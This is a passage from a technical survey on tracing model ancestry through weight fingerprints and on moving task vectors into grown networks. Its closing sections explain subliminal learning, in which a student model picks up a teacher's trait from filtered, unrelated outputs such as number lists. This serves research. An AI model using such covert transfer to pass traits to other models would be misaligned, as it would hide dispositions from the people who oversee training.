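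Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5, a day after the analysis appeared on GitHub. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab acknowledged using some open-source code from other language models. Shared code alone wouldn't explain similar trained weights, though similar designs and training settings might explain part of the similarity. Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

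A correlation of 0.927 suggests shared ancestry, but it should be compared against a background of more than twelve models. Unrelated transformers can share broad trends, such as weights that get larger from the lower layers to the upper ones, and these trends raise the correlation.

Later assessments of the method are mostly favourable. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) measured its accuracy at 99.6% on a benchmark of model ancestry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) made it one of four signals in a public tool. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 documented descendants and gave no false matches among 107 pairs of unrelated models.

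*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) is more critical of the method. They found that its scores for independently trained models overlapped with its scores for different sizes in one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The method did give high scores to models that shared a base model, which is the relationship HonestAGI alleged.

None of these assessments settles where Pangu came from. Zhang and Goldstein list it as a model of "unclear origin". Bin Adil and Aamir say that no neutral party could repeat the calculations during the dispute. Their tool reports a match as statistically consistent with descent, not as proof of it.

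### Newer methods and the case of SOLAR

SOLAR is a useful test because its descent from Mistral 7B is public and the two models have different numbers of layers. Four methods gave these results:

| Method | What it compares | Result for SOLAR and Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| modelDNA | Statistics and samples of the weights | No match, because the layer counts differ |
| REEF | Internal signals on the same text | 0.32, below many unrelated pairs |
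| FNF | Groups of units that are active together | 0.57 |
| MDIR | Orientation of the weight tables | Identifies the source of SOLAR's layers |

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is a functional fingerprint, meaning it compares how models respond to text. It ran ten passages through both models and used a technique from brain imaging to find 64 groups of units in each model that tend to be active together. It then tracked each group's average activity from token to token, correlated every group in one model with every group in the other, and reported the highest correlation. The models can differ in width because the method compares activity over time, not individual units.

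Liu and colleagues regard a score above 0.5 as strong evidence of common origin. Two independently trained models with Llama 2's design scored 0.30 and 0.21 against it, well below SOLAR's 0.574. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.575 against Qwen1.5-7B and 0.537 against the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. A score near 0.57 can therefore suggest that two models are related, but it can't distinguish a grown child from another model in the same family.

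REEF, an earlier method, gave Qwen2.5-7B and the unrelated GLM4-9B a similarity score of 0.86 in the same study. *SELF* (2025) also reports a very high rate of false matches for REEF, and finds that manipulated inputs can make HuRef, another earlier method, support false claims of ownership. Chen, Shang and Liu found that a third method, AWM, did worse than chance at distinguishing models in the same series from independent models.

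Their replacement for HonestAGI's method is similar to the original. It uses the "spectral energy" of each table, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the weights average close to zero, this is roughly the standard deviation times a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation. The better results probably come mainly from including the feed-forward tables, which Yoon and colleagues leave out of their main score.

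MDIR, Zhang and Goldstein's method, uses a different property. Rotating the residual stream, and adjusting every table to match, leaves a transformer's function essentially unchanged. The loss therefore gives training no reason to rotate the stream, and a descendant keeps roughly its ancestor's orientation. MDIR finds the rotation that best maps one model's vocabulary table onto the other's. If the models are related, this rotation is close to a simple matching of coordinates, and a number c measures how close. For unrelated models of width n, the probability of reaching c by chance is at most about

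n! · exp(−c²/2).

With n = 1,024 and c = 410, this is about 10⁻³³⁸⁰⁰. A probability this small rules out coincidence but doesn't show who copied whom, or when. In Zhang and Goldstein's experiment, two networks that started from the same random weights and trained on different text also counted as related.

Applied to SOLAR's value tables, the method recovered the order in which Upstage had copied the layers. The method also works when the vocabulary has been replaced, which matters because Pangu and Qwen split text into tokens differently. Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new vocabulary table that started at zero. After about 5 billion tokens of training, all 896 of its coordinates matched those of the original.

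Some traces in a network's weights date from before training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found that a transformer with random weights favours certain tokens when it reads random input, and that which tokens it favours depends on those initial weights. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one set of random weights favoured token 23,062 and another favoured token 20,694. These biases persist through training strongly enough to identify a model. A function-preserving child would start with whatever remains of its parent's biases, so the random initial weights of a small network could influence a much larger one.

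### Descent without similar behaviour

A fingerprint can show that one model descends from another, but not that the two share dispositions, because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves while hardly changing its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between weights sampled from Llama 2 7B and from Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of it. Their tool identified the right parent but misclassified Nous-Hermes as a copy stored at a different numerical precision.

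A fingerprint can also survive the loss of a model's abilities. Zhang and Goldstein added noise as strong as the weights to the vocabulary table of Qwen3-0.6B. The model's MMLU score fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, but MDIR still measured 99.8% of the maximum agreement with the original.

### Expanding a task vector

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the parent, changing its weights from θ to θ + τ. The difference τ is the task vector. If a growth operator M only copies weights, multiplies them by fixed numbers and inserts zeros, it is linear:

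M(θ + τ) = M(θ) + M(τ).

The developer can therefore expand τ by the same rule and add it to the untrained child, which gives exactly the weights that growing the fine-tuned parent would have produced. If M is also function-preserving, the child computes the same function as the fine-tuned parent, however large τ is.

In the earlier example, the parent had a hidden unit with incoming weights (2, 1) and outgoing weight 4, and the child had two copies of it, each with outgoing weight 2. If fine-tuning raises the parent's outgoing weight to 5, the expanded task vector adds 0.5 to each copy's outgoing weight. On the input (2, 1), the fine-tuned parent gives 3·1 + 5·5 = 28, and the updated child gives 3·1 + 2.5·5 + 2.5·5 = 28.

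This works only if the rule stays fixed. If M chooses units at random, both expansions must use the same choices, and any noise should be added only to M(θ). OT-DUS calculates its matching from the weights, so it might match the fine-tuned parent's units differently. The equation holds for SOLAR's method, but the result is a SOLAR-style expansion of the fine-tuned parent, which doesn't compute the same function as that parent.

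The exact result has little practical use, since the developer could grow the fine-tuned parent instead. It would be more useful to add the task vector to a child that has had months of continued pretraining. By then the child's weights are M(θ) + d, where d is the change in its weights since growth. The same change to one weight can now have a different effect because other weights have changed.

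Suppose training the child has changed the copies' outgoing weights from 2 and 2 to 3 and −1, and fine-tuning the parent has raised the second incoming weight of the parent's unit by 1. On the input (2, 1), the expanded change raises each copy's activity by 1. This would have added 2 + 2 = 4 to the untrained child's output, as in the parent, but it adds only 3 − 1 = 2 to the trained child's.

The loss of accuracy could be large. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the fine-tuned versions of a base model that people combine usually have cosine similarities of at least 0.99. The upcycled experts that He and colleagues trained at a high learning rate were much less similar than that to their parent's layers.

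### Measurements between networks of different sizes

No published study appears to have moved a task vector into a child network that was grown and then trained further. The closest measurements use separately pretrained networks, a harder case because their units have no common origin.

*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) moved task vectors from an image classifier to a wider one pretrained on a different dataset. Padding the task vector with zeros lowered average accuracy on eight tasks by 0.26 points. The paper's method, THESEUS, first runs the same images through both networks. For each layer, it finds the rotations that best map the smaller network's inputs and outputs onto the larger one's, then applies them to both sides of the task vector, much as LiGO applies its two width matrices to a weight table.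 This raised accuracy by 5.83 points with one batch of images and 7.84 with two, compared with 31.63 from fine-tuning the larger network directly.

For an untrained child made with HyperCloning, THESEUS would find the exact expansion. Each internal vector x in the parent becomes (x, x) in the child, and the best length-preserving map turns x into (x, x)/√2. Applying this map to both sides of τ gives four blocks of τ/2, which is HyperCloning's rule for weight tables inside the network. As the child trains, a developer could recalculate the rotations from its current signals. This might expand τ more accurately than the original rule, but it has not been tested.

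To change depth as well as width, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, no longer move the task vector itself. Their method, ARIADNE, measures how fine-tuning changed the output of each block in the source network and rotates that change to fit the corresponding block of the target. It then calculates new weights for the target's last feed-forward table that would produce the same change. The gains in average accuracy between two vision transformers, in percentage points, were:

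| Method | Smaller to larger | Larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|
| THESEUS, adapted to different depths | 1.72 | −0.01 |
| BiCo, a related method | 3.18 | 1.14 |
| ARIADNE | 10.68 | 12.00 |
| Fine-tuning the target directly | 20.71 | 26.24 |

ARIADNE achieved about half of the gain from fine-tuning, but the gain varied between tasks. In the larger network, accuracy at recognizing photographed house numbers rose from 67.7% to 90.9%, while accuracy at recognizing car models stayed at 93.0%. None of these tests measured a disposition such as refusal.

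### Subliminal learning

A parent can also influence its child through text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output that is unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, the researchers remove anything that might refer to owls, and a student trained on the lists comes to prefer owls too.

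Their theorem applies to a teacher and student that start from the same weights. The teacher takes a small gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards a preference for owls. The student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs. To first order, the student's weights don't move away from the teacher's, and the student's loss on the trait doesn't rise.

The reason is short, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) both show. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights and J the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs. Teacher and student have the same J because they started from the same weights. Their outputs therefore differ by about JΔ, and with squared error and learning rate η, the student's step is ηJᵀJΔ. The product of this step with Δ is

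Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. It is zero only if the training outputs reveal nothing about Δ.

For example, suppose a network multiplies its two inputs by the weights (1, 1) and adds the results. Training on the "trait" input (1, 1) moves the teacher's weights to (1.2, 1.2), so its output on that input rises from 2 to 2.4. The student starts with the original weights and trains to match the teacher only on the input (1, −3), where the teacher outputs −2.4 and the student outputs −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the student's weights to (0.96, 1.12). Its output on the trait input rises to 2.08, although it never trained on that input.

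The theorem covers only one step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the same alignment later in training.

### What carries over to a grown child

Suppose the teacher is a fine-tuned parent and the student is the untrained child. They have different numbers of weights, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But if M is linear and function-preserving, the fine-tuned parent computes the same function as a network of the child's size with weights M(θ) + M(τ). The student starts at M(θ), so training it on the parent's outputs is equivalent to training it on the outputs of a teacher of its own size that started from the same weights and moved by M(τ).

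The same calculation then applies with Δ = M(τ). For a small τ, the child's first step as the student has a non-negative inner product with the expanded task vector, so the child moves towards the fine-tuned parent or at right angles to that direction.

The guarantee about the trait's loss doesn't carry over in general, because it requires Δ to be a gradient step at the student's own size, and M(τ) is an expanded step from a smaller network. The child's extra weights can push the loss the other way.

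Suppose a parent has a single weight of 1 on a feature that is −1 for the trait prompt and +1 for the training prompt. The child copies this weight and adds a unit that outputs 2 on both prompts, with an outgoing weight of 0. Fine-tuning the parent lowers its weight to 0.9, which raises its output on the trait prompt from −1 to −0.9. The fine-tuned parent is the child's teacher. On the training prompt, the teacher outputs 0.9 and the child outputs 1. One step of training the child to match the teacher on this prompt, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the child's old weight to 0.99, closer to the teacher's, and its new weight to −0.02. The child's output on the trait prompt becomes −0.99 − 0.04 = −1.03, which is further from the teacher's −0.9 than its original output of −1.

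The full theorem holds if the child consists of identical copies and the developer rescales the learning rates as Ma and colleagues describe, because such a child behaves like a student the same size as the parent.

All of this is an untested inference, and it applies only at the moment of growth, because continued pretraining moves the child away from the shared starting point.

### Does the shared starting point matter in practice?

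Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that teacher and student must share their initial weights because the signal passes through accidental connections in the network, not through meaning. Their explanation is supported by an experiment in which they added the same random noise to both models' weights, and the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

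Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the requirement directly in a study from October 2026. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on those sequences. They measured how much the probability of the animal's name rose compared with a matched control. The medians below, in percentage points, count only runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control:

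| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median effect in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia:** same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| **OLMo:** same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
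| Different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |

Some transfer can therefore occur without shared initial weights, contrary to Hadley and Gultepe's claim. Sharing them made the effect larger in Pythia but gave no clear advantage in OLMo. The median overstates the effect across model sizes because it excludes the 82% of those runs that didn't exceed every control.

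Some of the transfer between different models probably doesn't depend on their weights. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In same-model tests, the random numbers kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In a separate experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A preference passed from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one, but almost none of it remained when the researchers removed animal names from the training objective.

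Sharing all the weights doesn't guarantee a strong effect either. When Tang and colleagues started the teacher and student from the same early Pythia checkpoint, little of the teacher's preference transferred, although the teacher had learned it almost perfectly. The theorem predicts the direction of the student's first step but not how far the student will go.

Researchers also disagree about whether the theorem, which assumes plain gradient descent, describes the right kind of training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters when training used plain gradient descent or updated all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs.

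The two Pythia sizes share no initial weights, so their result is little evidence of how a grown child would respond. Before any further training, the child might respond almost as strongly as its parent, but after long pretraining it might respond no more than an unrelated network. A researcher could test this by having a fine-tuned parent write number sequences and training four students on them: the original parent, the child before further training, the child after further pretraining, and a network of the child's size trained from scratch.
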